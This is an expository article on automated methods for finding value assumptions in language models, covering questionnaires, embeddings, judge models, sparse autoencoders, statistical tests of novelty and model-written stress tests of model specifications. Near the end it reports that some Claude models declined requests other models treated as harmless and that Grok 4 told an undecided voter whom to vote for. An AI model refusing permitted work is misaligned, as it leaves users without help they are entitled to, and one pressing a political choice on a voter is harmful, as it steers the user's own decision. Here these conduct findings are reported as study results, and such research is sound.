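# Automated discovery of unanticipated value assumptions in language models

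## Value assumptions and the limit of tests designed in advance

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions. People ask these models many questions that facts alone do not settle, and the answers depend on judgements about what is good, normal or important. Such a judgement is a value assumption when it shapes a model's output, whether or not the output states it. Researchers have mostly studied value assumptions with questionnaires, which measure the dimensions their designers chose. Newer work uses automated search to look for assumptions that no designer thought of.

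Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their 81-year-old father can no longer live alone and they don't know what to do. One answer compares assisted-living homes, lists questions to ask on a visit, and advises the user to protect their job and watch for burnout. Another starts with which of the children has a spare room, how they might take turns caring for him at night, and when to hire a nurse for relief. Either might be good advice, but the two rest on different unstated judgements about how families ought to live.

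| | The care-home answer | The move-in answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides the care | Professionals, whom the family pays and supervises | The children |
| What is normal | Generations live apart | Generations can share a house |
| Whose interests weigh most | The user's career and health count about as much as the father's comfort | The father's comfort comes first and the children's plans bend |
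| Who decides | The user | The children together |
| What is the fallback | Moving in together | Paid care |

Both answers also assume that the child arranges the father's future and that the father has little part in it. A reader can easily miss this assumption without a different answer to compare. Both answers also guess at the family's finances and country, which the user never mentioned (an unmarked default).

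One way to test for a value assumption is to imagine the judgement reversed and see whether the advice would change. If children owed their parents care at home, the care-home answer would have to begin differently. The test also helps distinguish value assumptions from stated opinions, factual errors and style. A model can avoid stating an opinion such as "adult children should look after their parents", remark that all families are different, and still make a value assumption by listing five care homes. A user can look up and correct a factual error, such as a wrong claim about which fees public insurance covers. Stylistic features, such as bullet points and a warm opening line, can be removed without changing the advice.

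In practice, comparing models turns up differences in style along with differences in values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared two small models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2, on the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token (a word or piece of a word) by how much more likely one model was to produce it than the other, giving more weight to tokens that at least one model was likely to produce. "Freedom" was the token most typical of Llama. The token most typical of Gemma was the pair of asterisks that marks bold type, closely followed by "Love". A search that ranks differences by size will return both kinds, and someone has to separate them.

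### How a model acquires value assumptions

Most of a model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict ordinary text, and that text has political leanings. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three open model families and used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents were political. In both the pretraining and later training data, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones, depending on the dataset. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated with the models' stances at r = 0.88. A correlation over eight issues cannot establish cause, but it was already present in most models that had only been pretrained, as one would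 expect if the text were the source.

Developers then fine-tune the model on example conversations. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout this process and measured their stances on topics such as immigration and abortion. Fine-tuning set the stances, often very early, and the choice of examples strongly affected them. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. Training it on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, hardly changed that probability but raised support for immigration by 0.15.

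The next stage uses human preference data. People compare pairs of answers, and developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Bhatia and colleagues found that this stage rarely changed the model's values, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. In the father's case, annotators might choose the clearer of two care-home answers, which would give no information about whether the children should take him in. When the researchers built a preference dataset in which the paired answers deliberately expressed different values, preference training did change the model's values.

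Reward models add their own assumptions because developers build them from pretrained language models. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical preference data. The Llama versions favoured words of agency, such as "success", while the Gemma versions favoured words of communion, such as "friends". It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to reduce the difference. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both the others after training on that many pairs.

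Some developers also write down the values they want. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is the best-known example. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the text directly in training to generate synthetic data and rank responses. In the accompanying post, *Claude's new constitution*, the company claims that the constitution's content directly shapes the model's behaviour but concedes that outputs might not always live up to it.

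A model can pick up an assumption about ageing parents from the text, the examples and the comparisons used in this process, without anyone deciding what it should assume. When that happens, no document records the assumption.

### Targeted probes

A targeted probe is a test that measures a dimension its designer chose in advance. Political orientation tests are the most familiar kind. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave each of 11 such tests ten times to each of 24 chat models between December 2023 and January 2024. A script sent each item separately, with the permitted answers and a line urging the model to choose one, and GPT-3.5 matched the reply to a permitted answer. Most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre, but the Nolan Test classed most of the same models as centrist. Five base models, which had only been pretrained, scored near the centre.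 Rozado called this result inconclusive because random answers also score near the centre and, on average, 42% of the base models' replies were invalid. The study covered GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and their contemporaries, so it is now dated.

The other common instrument comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed ten basic human values. In brief, following the definitions that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, give:

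- self-direction: independent thought and action
- stimulation: novelty and challenge
- hedonism: pleasure for oneself
- achievement: success by social standards
- power: status and control over people and resources
- security: safety and stability
- conformity: restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms
- tradition: respect for the customs of one's culture or religion
- benevolence: the welfare of people close to oneself
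- universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature

Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The usual questionnaire, which *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) applies to language models, has 40 items. Each describes a fictional person, and respondents rate on a six-point scale how similar that person is to them. The method scales easily. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) covers 106 models and about 31.8 million queries, and reduces each model's answers in each context to ten numbers.

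### The argument for open-ended search

The case against relying on such instruments has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A test scores only the dimensions its items cover.
2. Auditors choose items from dimensions they already know.
3. So an assumption outside their list leaves no trace in the scores.

The claim about scoring is close to arithmetic. In simplified form, the score on dimension *k* is a weighted sum,

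S_k = Σ_q w_kq · x_q

where x_q is the answer to item *q* as a number and w_kq is the weight of that item on the dimension. An assumption can vanish from this sum in three ways. It may affect no answer at all, it may affect only answers whose weight is zero, or it may affect several answers whose weighted changes cancel.

Zero weights and cancellation both occur in real tests. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the scoring of the Political Compass, a popular test of 62 propositions, by submitting 372 random answer sheets to its website and fitting weights to the results. They found that 18 propositions affect the economic score and 43 affect the social score. The remaining one, on whether free markets need limits on monopolistic multinationals, affects neither, so a model's answer to it doesn't change the result. Cancellation occurred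 with the smallest model they tested, Gemma 3 1B, which chose an extreme option on nearly 80% of the items but scored near the centre because its answers had no consistent political direction.

They could see this only by going back to the individual answers, so part of the limit comes from combining answers into totals. Individual answers contain more information than the totals, and a model's free-text replies contain more still. Rozado accepted the criticism of forced-choice questions and recommended that future work examine open-ended answers.

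The premise about auditors fits common practice fairly well. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) lists the established frameworks: Schwartz's values, Rokeach's value survey, Moral Foundations Theory, Hofstede's cultural dimensions and Social Value Orientation. All of them predate language models. Rozado chose his tests by Google search rank and academic background. The lists do grow, and the revised Schwartz questionnaire, which *AI and My Values* (2026) uses, has 57 items for 19 values. An audit that reports ten scores therefore cannot make all the distinctions that the newer version makes.

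One partial exception is the study by Bhatia and colleagues, who took their questions from a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries and derived 11 topics from those prompts. But they scored every answer as support, neutral or oppose. That scale fits the father's case badly because the user asked for practical help, and there is no proposal to support or oppose.

Defenders of questionnaires can reasonably reply that value assumptions tend to go together, so one that no item covers may still shift the answers to related items. A model that assumes that children nurse their parents, for example, might well score higher on tradition and benevolence. In a real case, Christian and colleagues first found "Love" and "Freedom" by searching the reward models' whole vocabularies, without a list of values. When they then applied two published word lists, one for agency and communion and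 one for five moral foundations, models built on Gemma and Llama differed on those too, so an auditor with only the word lists would have noticed some difference.

It is less clear what that auditor would have noticed. A raised benevolence score is compatible with many assumptions and does not identify which one produced it. Questionnaire answers are also an unreliable guide to the advice a model actually gives. Zhang and colleagues gave ten recent models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the 40-item questionnaire and then 1,440 questions built from scenarios in which two of Schwartz's values conflict. In the scenarios, the relative priority of tradition rose in all ten models, by 0.78 points on average, while that of conformity fell in nine, with an average change of −0.99. Anyone who had predicted the advice about the father from the questionnaire alone would probably have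 put too little weight on tradition. If an unlisted assumption is unrelated to every item, the scores do not change, and the auditor has no way to detect it.

The conclusion should therefore be weaker. An assumption outside the list may affect the scores, but an auditor could rarely identify it from them. That seems enough to justify open-ended discovery, a search that outputs the dimension itself. Targeted probes are still useful because they are the simpler way to track a dimension once someone has named it. Open-ended discovery also has some of the same difficulty, because researchers have to run the models on a set of prompts, called the prompt bank. If no prompt in the bank relates to the care of old people, the difference between the two answers to the father's case may never appear.

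### Embeddings, clusters and judge models

Nobody can read a hundred thousand answers, so discovery methods lean on a few standard tools. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that represents a text. A separate model produces it, and its training places texts of similar meaning close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for two embeddings *a* and *b* is

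cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Bhatia and colleagues used it to find training examples related to their test questions, keeping every example with a similarity of at least 0.5.

Clustering sorts embeddings into groups whose members lie near one another. Ceron and colleagues divided their sampled political documents into 60 clusters to compare the topics of left-leaning and right-leaning text. The algorithm doesn't label the groups, so a person or a model must read some members of each group and name it. The researcher usually sets the number of groups. Embeddings also tend to reflect topic strongly, which is a problem for studying values. The care-home answer and the move-in answer are both about an old man who needs help, so they could easily fall into the same cluster.

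A judge model is a language model that labels or scores text in place of a human reader. Bhatia and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question, an answer and a topic, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to support, neutral and oppose. Two of the researchers checked 100 cases and agreed with it 92% of the time. On the harder task of scoring how strongly an answer expresses one of Schwartz's values, Zhang and colleagues report correlations between 0.735 and 0.804 among two judge models and three human annotators. GPT-4o agreed with the humans about as closely as they agreed with each other. Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. Rozado's automated labels matched his own for 93% of chat-model replies but only 56% of the often incoherent replies from base models. A judge model may also share the assumption it is supposed to detect, and high agreement with a few human annotators would not rule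 that out if they share it too.

Most discovery methods combine these tools in the same order. Researchers choose a prompt bank, say a thousand requests for family advice, and collect outputs from one or more models. Then a person reading clusters of outputs, or a language model called a proposer, describes what the outputs have in common or how they differ. A proposer reads samples of text and suggests hypotheses such as "model A more often expects relatives to provide the care".

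The last step is to check the description on new outputs, because with enough candidate descriptions, some will fit the original sample by luck. A judge model marks whether the description applies to each new answer, ideally without being told which model wrote it. If the description applies to both models equally often, the researchers drop it. They can also test the method itself with an injected difference, which is a change they deliberately make to a model. For example, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to favour ten words associated with respect for authority, then compared several scoring formulas by how well each one recovered those words.

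## What it means for a discovered assumption to be new

Both answers about the 81-year-old father assumed that he would have little part in the decision. Suppose an automated search over family-advice prompts returned that very hypothesis: the model plans for old parents without consulting them. A geriatric nurse would probably have predicted it, and ethicists already have a word, paternalism, for deciding on people's behalf for their own good. But perhaps nobody had shown that this model does it, and perhaps its scores on Schwartz's values give no hint of it. Whether the finding is new depends on which of four senses of the word one has in mind:

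1. unexpected: the auditor did not anticipate the finding
2. unnamed: the literature has no name for the dimension
3. unreported: the dimension has a name, but nobody had shown that the assumption holds of this model
4. unpredicted: scores on known axes do not predict scores on the new dimension

By these definitions, a finding cannot be both unnamed and unreported, but the other combinations are possible. A finding stops being unexpected once the auditor has read about it, and stops being unnamed once someone names it, even though the model hasn't changed. When a developer releases a new model, even a well-documented assumption is unreported for that model until someone repeats the test. Whether a dimension is unpredicted depends on which known axes and prompts the researchers use.

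### Old values in new places, and new names for old values

Some findings show a familiar value in a setting where few people would look for it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched preference data for the features that human raters reward, without listing any features beforehand. One result, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) count as a surprise in *Position*, was that answers emphasising environmental sustainability tended to lose. Care for nature has been part of Schwartz's universalism for decades, so the value itself was already known. The new finding was that raters in a chat dataset marked answers down for it. An auditor who looked only at a total score for universalism could have missed this.

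A fine-grained value under a familiar heading is harder to classify as new or already known. Two models might get the same benevolence score even though one assumes that caring for a parent means nursing them oneself and the other assumes that it means making sure someone does it well. "Benevolence" accurately describes both assumptions, but it doesn't show the difference that matters to the user.

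Psychologists have had this problem with their questionnaires, and *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* describes the two mistakes it leads to. In the jingle fallacy, researchers give two different measures the same label and treat them as equivalent. The paper's example is "orderliness" as a label for both "I do unexpected things" and "I can never find anything". In the jangle fallacy, researchers give one measure two labels, such as "grit" and "conscientiousness", and treat them as two traits. An auditor risks the jingle fallacy by dismissing the nursing assumption as "just benevolence", and the jangle fallacy by announcing "filial self-sacrifice" as a new value.

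The jangle fallacy, mistaking two names for two different things, looks like the greater danger for automated search, since a language model can easily produce new phrases. The system in Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, proposes and checks differences between two collections of text, and it sometimes returned the same complaint about rude airline staff in two wordings. Such overlap can be extensive in psychology, where a single general factor captures most of the variance across 34 common relationship measures, according to the subtitle of *Predicting relationship quality with itself?* But *Beyond redundancy* warns against overcorrecting. It argues that because standard statistical tools detect redundancy fairly easily, psychologists have worried about duplicate names and paid less attention to different things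 that share a name.

Embeddings offer a quick first check on whether a dimension already has a name. *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* used them to flag pairs of psychological scales that seem to measure the same thing under different labels. One pair was a "conscientiousness" scale and an "organization" scale with seven items in common. Another was "happiness" and "forcefulness", which shared few or no items but both had items about confidence. An auditor could embed the description of a discovered value alongside descriptions of every value in the published lists and read the closest matches. This would catch many old values under new names, but it compares only wording, and two differently worded values may still be correlated in a model's answers.

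### Acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones

The position paper by Peng and colleagues on sparse autoencoders draws a related distinction between methods that start from a concept and methods that produce one. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a numerical representation of text, such as an embedding or a model's internal activity, as a few active features out of many. Researchers can give most of these features a short label, such as "economic inequality" or "direct requests or demands".

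Sparse autoencoders had done badly in two large evaluations. Peng and colleagues recount that Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) set 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers built on the autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers built directly on the model's internal activity. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts, and four simpler methods detected them better than sparse autoencoders did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model write about a chosen concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by giving sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

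Peng and colleagues reply that in all these tasks the concept was an input, because someone had already decided what to look for, such as basketball players. An autoencoder is at a disadvantage in such tasks because its reconstruction contains less information than the original representation. Modern models are also good at following an instruction to mention something, but the instruction has to name the concept. When the question is what distinguishes two sets of texts, the concept is the output, and an autoencoder supplies a long but manageable list of candidates from which a simple statistical procedure can choose.

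The second part of the argument is that an unreliable feature does less damage in discovery than in detection. If a feature fires on only half the texts that contain its concept, a detector built on it misses the other half. In discovery, the feature only has to suggest the concept. Researchers can then have a judge model label all the texts for that concept directly, without using the feature again.

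The main evidence comes from HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. The method trains an autoencoder on text embeddings, selects the features that best predict an outcome, and has a language model label them. On headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant on new data, compared with at most 24 for any method it was compared with. The same five people wrote the position paper, so independent comparisons would strengthen the case.

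The larger limit here is the meaning of "unknown". In a footnote, Peng and colleagues explain that a concept is unknown when the researcher cannot specify beforehand which concept answers the question, even though the concept itself may be familiar. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is might not know that surprise in a headline predicts clicks. By this definition, a search that compared two models and returned "more left-leaning" would have discovered an unknown concept. The definition therefore covers findings that are unexpected or unreported but does not address the other two senses. HypotheSAEs makes the stronger claim that it found hypotheses on two of the datasets that earlier detailed analyses had missed. That makes them unreported for those datasets, though their concepts may still be ordinary.

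Peng and colleagues also concede that their summary makes the division look neater than it is. Some recent work gets good results from autoencoders on known concepts, and a critic could argue that the most important problems, such as controlling what a model does, start from known concepts. One could add that the list of candidates is finite. If the texts used to train the autoencoder never vary in whether old people are consulted, it has little reason to learn a feature for that, and a later selection step can't choose a feature the autoencoder hasn't learned.

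### Recovering an injected difference

Zhong and colleagues tested their system on 300 problems with planted differences. For each problem, a language model wrote two collections of text that differed in two of three attributes (topic, genre and language). The system received a goal that specified which kind of difference to find. If the goal was to find differences in topic, for example, it had to report that one collection was more about sport and ignore the more obvious fact that this collection was in English and the other in French. The best version used GPT-4 to propose hypotheses, included the goal in the prompt and used a second model to check the hypotheses. It gave the right answer 27% of the time, compared with 8% without the checking step.

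These figures measure sensitivity, the chance that a method finds a difference when one exists, but they cannot measure novelty. The researchers chose sport and put it in the texts themselves, so they already had a name for the difference and knew it was there. Even if it were statistically independent of every known axis, that would only reflect how they built the problem. Zhong and colleagues say that the benchmark might not reflect usefulness in real applications, and they collected 675 real problems without reference answers to study that. Later studies that inject personas cannot measure novelty either, for the same reason.

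If a method misses most planted differences, finding nothing is weak evidence that two models share their assumptions. A method that recovers most planted differences may still miss unanticipated ones. A proposer can easily suggest a common word like "sport", but an assumption that nobody has described may be much harder to put into words. The recovery rate for planted differences applies to unanticipated ones only if the two are about equally hard to find, and estimating what remains unfound requires further assumptions of its own.

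### Why expectations have to be on paper

Zhong and colleagues also tried to rate novelty directly. Their raters judged whether someone who knew the goal could think of the finding in five minutes without looking at the data. For an airline comparing bad reviews with good ones, "contain more negative language" scores 0, complaints about the crew score 1, and a language barrier with the crew scores 2. Zhong and colleagues don't mark a finding down for seeming obvious in hindsight, noting that F = ma is easy to see in a plot of the right measurements but hard to think of without one.

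Three of the researchers applied the scale to 400 hypotheses. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.37, compared with 0.46 for how beneficial a finding would be and 0.56 for its relevance to the goal. The low figure is unsurprising, because people find it hard to judge whether they would have thought of an answer, such as "language barrier", after they have read it.

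Auditors can avoid this by writing down what they expect before the search runs. Each auditor would see the names of the models and a description of the prompt bank, list the differences they expect and the direction of each, and date the list. Afterwards, someone who did not write the lists would match them against the findings. The auditors also have to set the matching rule before the search, since "the models differ about family" could otherwise count as a prediction of almost anything in the father's case. More auditors with more time will predict more of the findings, so a claim that 12 of 40 findings were unexpected means little without the number of auditors and the hours they spent. It would be sensible to have a language model write a list too. If it predicts most of the findings without any data, the search has mostly confirmed what was already predictable.

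Without such a record, "unexpected" can mean very little. Zhong and colleagues selected 21 of their system's 3,296 discoveries for human raters to check, and 13 passed. One of the 13 was that headlines from 2020 discuss the coronavirus more often than headlines from 2019 do.

### Testing whether known axes predict the new one

The last sense of "new" is "unpredicted", which doesn't depend on anyone's memory or vocabulary and which researchers can test with numbers. For example, they could test whether the hypothesis that a model leaves elderly parents out of decisions was unpredicted.

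A judge model first scores every answer in the prompt bank on the new dimension, say from 0 to 10. It also scores every answer on the known axes, such as Schwartz's ten values and left–right. The researchers then divide the prompts into two groups. On the first group they fit a regression, a formula that predicts the new score from a weighted sum of the known ones. They apply the formula to the second group and compute

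R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the actual score of answer *i*, ŷᵢ is the predicted score and ȳ is the average. R² is the share of variance that the known axes explain. It equals 1 for perfect prediction and 0 when the formula does no better than the average.

The second group of prompts is essential for checking whether the regression's fit holds up. If the researchers had only one score per model, with ten models and ten Schwartz values, a regression could normally reproduce any further set of ten numbers exactly, including random ones, but the formula would fail on new data.

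It is tempting to read 1 − R² as the new part of the dimension. But some of the variance is scoring noise, which no predictor could explain. Let reliability, *r*, be the share of the variance in the new scores that would recur if the researchers repeated the scoring. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they predict brain responses, and they call the best achievable result the noise ceiling. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* derives the ceiling for a correlation as the square root of the true variance divided by the measured variance. Squaring it gives *r*, so R² cannot be expected to exceed *r*, and the share of the reliable variance that the known axes leave unexplained is

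(r − R²) / r

Suppose, for illustration, that the reliability r is 0.75 and R² is 0.45. Then 0.45 of the total variance is explained, 0.25 is noise, and 0.30 is reliable but unexplained. The unexplained share of the reliable variance is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. Using 1 − R² = 0.55 instead would count the noise as part of the discovery.

Researchers usually estimate *r* from repetitions. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* describes splitting repeated measurements into random halves many times and comparing the halves each time. In language model studies, a judge model that reads the same answer twice may make the same mistake both times, which makes *r* too high and the unexplained share too large. Generating new answers and adding a second judge model would give a more cautious estimate.

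### When the known axes are noisy too

The correction deals only with noise in the new scores. Noise in the known-axis scores also makes a dimension look newer than it is, and the effect can be large. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulate an example in which ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days and correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the correlation (−0.02), but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.40, leaves a correlation of 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales seemed to help predict deaths even after controlling for the heat ratings.

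The worked example has the same weakness. If the new dimension is a known axis under another name, and the scores on that axis have a reliability of 0.60, the expected R² is 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45, which is the value in the example. The formula would then give 40% as the new share of the dimension, even though none of it is new.

If *a* is the reliability of the known-axis score, correcting for measurement error in both scores replaces (r − R²)/r with 1 − R²/(r × a). For a single known axis and the numbers above, the result changes as follows.

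| Assumed reliability of the known axis | Reliable share left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.00 |

With several axes, the reliability of the combined prediction replaces *a*. *From sound to source* makes this kind of correction for brain responses to sounds, estimating the reliability of both the measured and the predicted response. When the reliability is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed values, as in the table, and reporting where the conclusion changes.

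Collecting more data makes two measures of the same trait more likely to pass as separate traits, because a larger sample makes any leftover correlation easier to detect. In their calculations, the chance of this error exceeds 65% once the sample reaches 300, if each measure has a respectable reliability of 0.8 and the trait correlates at 0.5 with the outcome. A search over a hundred thousand answers is therefore highly vulnerable to it.

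A dimension can still pass the stricter test, however. Westfall and Yarkoni compared two personality inventories that 604 people had completed, one with five factors and one with six. In ordinary regressions, the two versions of extraversion often seemed to predict behaviour independently of each other, as did the two versions of conscientiousness and of openness. These separate contributions almost vanished when a model accounted for measurement error. The sixth factor, honesty-humility, still predicted some behaviours beyond the other five, and a newly discovered value assumption should likewise add to what known ones predict.

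Correcting a score for reliability doesn't show what the score measures. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* reports Borsboom and Mellenbergh's objection that such corrections assume the validity of the construct they are supposed to support. For example, a judge model's score for "leaves the parent out" might track the length of the answer. That score could look like a new assumption, because it would be reliable and Schwartz's values might not predict it, even though it had nothing to do with old people. Length and formatting therefore belong among the predictors, along with the known axes.

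### Holding a known axis fixed during the search

Researchers can also apply the idea earlier, so that the search itself avoids what they already know about. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) begins with a finding by Taddy (2013) that talk of national parks predicts a US politician's party. This is because public land and party support both vary by state, not because parks are a partisan issue. A search that looks only for the best overall predictors will return correlations like this one.

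Their remedy is to name the background variable beforehand and look for differences within the groups it defines. One version subtracts each group's average from every feature and from the outcome, gives rare groups extra weight, and selects the features that still predict the outcome. Xu and colleagues tested it on two collections of congressional bill summaries with planted differences, where the topics of interest were rare in one collection. It scored 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the output matched the planted differences, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary search.

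This version assumes that a difference runs in the same direction in every group. One model might defer to relatives more than another in questions about ageing parents but less in questions about teenagers, and an overall comparison would show no difference. To detect such reversals, Xu and colleagues used a second version that lets each feature have a different effect in each group. Only this version recovered the reversals in their tests, but it was unreliable when groups were small.

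An auditor of value assumptions could use the left–right score as the background variable, sort answers into bands by that score, and search within each band. The search would then be less likely to find the left–right difference again. Westfall and Yarkoni's warning still applies, because a noisy score would put some answers in the wrong band, and the auditor could mistake the political difference remaining within a band for a new assumption.

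## Tests written by language models

A person writing test questions about honesty, money and family duty will probably run out of ideas after a few hundred. A language model can keep writing them for as long as there is funding to run it, so researchers increasingly use models to write tests. Whether this helps to find unanticipated assumptions depends on which part of the test the model invents. It may only reword a question that a person chose, or it may make up the situation, such as a daughter with a job offer abroad whose father has started having falls. Open-ended discovery requires more than either, because the search also has to find the value dimension to test.

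### Statements and dilemmas written to order

The first large model-written evaluation set dates from 2022. Later papers describe it as 135 categories of behaviour with 1,000 statements each, and researchers have reused the categories as a source of prompts for comparing models. People chose the categories and a model wrote the statements, so the set tests for behaviours that people had chosen in advance.

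The same project produced yes-or-no questions about the risks of advanced AI, and 1,040 of these were used to create a set of moral dilemmas called AIRiskDilemmas. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) describe the set in *Mind the Gap* and put its dilemmas to 24 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded each question into ten dilemmas. In one, an AI system monitoring a clinical trial must choose between two actions. A language model then labelled each action with the values behind it, and human annotators checked the labels. All the labels came from a list of 16 values that the dataset's makers had drawn from Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec. So although language models wrote the dilemmas and labelled the values in them, the labels were limited to terms that two developers had already published.

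Mahajan and colleagues criticise the two-option format of such tests. They asked models which of two values should take priority, and added the options "equally important" and "it depends". Between 48.2% and 100% of each model's replies were one of the added options. The researchers then ranked each model's values using only the replies that favoured one value, and compared this ranking with the model's choices in the dilemmas, which still allowed only two answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they added the extra options to the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few replies still favoured one value.

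A two-option item can therefore produce a preference that the model would not otherwise express. It can also exclude the most informative reply. If a model must choose between a care home and a spare room for the 81-year-old father, it cannot answer "it depends on what your father wants", which would show that it gives him a say.

The same model may write the questions and grade the answers, as GPT-4o did in Zhang and colleagues' study of value conflicts. If GPT-4o tends to overlook what old people want, it will write few scenarios in which that matters and will rarely flag answers that ignore it.

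### The stress test of model specifications

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test that started from a much longer list of values. The researchers wanted to find faults in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They reasoned that where a specification contradicts itself or leaves a gap, training gives inconsistent signals and different models end up favouring different values, so disagreement between models would point to the fault.

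The researchers started with 3,307 values that earlier research had extracted from real conversations with Claude. They drew 150,000 random pairs, less than 3% of the nearly 5.5 million possible. For each pair, one of three models (Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or OpenAI's o3) wrote a user's question that forces a trade-off between the two values. The model then wrote two more versions, in which the user strongly favours one value or the other. Of the 450,000 attempts, over 410,000 remained after the researchers removed refusals and unfinished questions.

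One pair was "task adherence" and "business optimization". In the resulting test, the user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

Twelve models then answered: five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Judge models often give inconsistent scores when asked for them directly, so the researchers had Claude 4 Opus write a rubric for each scenario. For each of the two values, the rubric described seven ways of answering, from extreme opposition to the value (0) to extreme favour (6). A judge model then matched every answer to the closest description. If "filial duty" were one of the values in the father's case, a model might score 0 for telling the user that children owe their parents nothing, and 6 for insisting that the user take him in whatever the consequences.

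The matching prompt included each model's name above its answer, so the judge model could have scored an answer partly on what it had learned in training about Grok or Claude. Hiding the names would have been an easy precaution.

The researchers measured disagreement on a scenario *x* among a set of models *M* as

D(x, M) = max( SD of the scores on value 1, SD of the scores on value 2 )

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average. Suppose that six models score 5 on the first value and six score 1. The average is 3, every score lies 2 away from it, and the standard deviation is 2. If all twelve score 3 on the second value, its standard deviation is 0. D is the larger of the two, so D = 2, which is above the researchers' cut-off of 1.5. A standard deviation can't exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest scores, so any scenario that passes must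 have at least two models three points apart.

The measure responds more to an even split than to a lone dissenter, as some invented scores show.

| Scores of the twelve models on one value | Standard deviation | Above 1.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Six score 5, six score 1 | 2.00 | Yes |
| Nine score 5, three score 1 | 1.73 | Yes |
| Eleven score 5, one scores 0 | 1.38 | No |
| All score 5 | 0 | No |

Zhang and colleagues separately counted each model's outlier answers, those that differed by at least four points from the answers of at least nine other models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most. Once, when an undecided voter asked which presidential candidate to choose, Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris. Claude models stood out more for declining requests that the other models treated as harmless.

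About 300,000 of the scenarios were different enough from one another to produce different behaviour. In over 220,000 of them at least two models disagreed significantly, and in over 70,000 most of the models diverged widely. These totals don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the generators had instructions to create conflicts and push users to extremes. The generators also refused many requests for high-risk biological and chemical scenarios, so the collection has too few of them.

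### From disagreement to faults in the document

To test the link with specifications, the researchers used OpenAI's Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed specification publicly available at the time. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole document, a scenario and an answer from one of the five OpenAI models. The researchers flagged an answer if most judges did not find it compliant. They did this for 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups.

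| | Random scenarios | Wide disagreement among all twelve models | Wide disagreement among the five OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No OpenAI model flagged | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one flagged | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five flagged | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The rise in the middle row is unsurprising, since five very different answers are more likely to include one that breaks a rule. The last row is better evidence, because such answers should also be more likely to include one that complies, yet the share of scenarios in which none complied rose from 1.1% to 5.1%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that in such cases the document is often at fault. For example, it requires models both to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid helping with dangerous requests, and some questions from people who may be researchers make it hard to do both.

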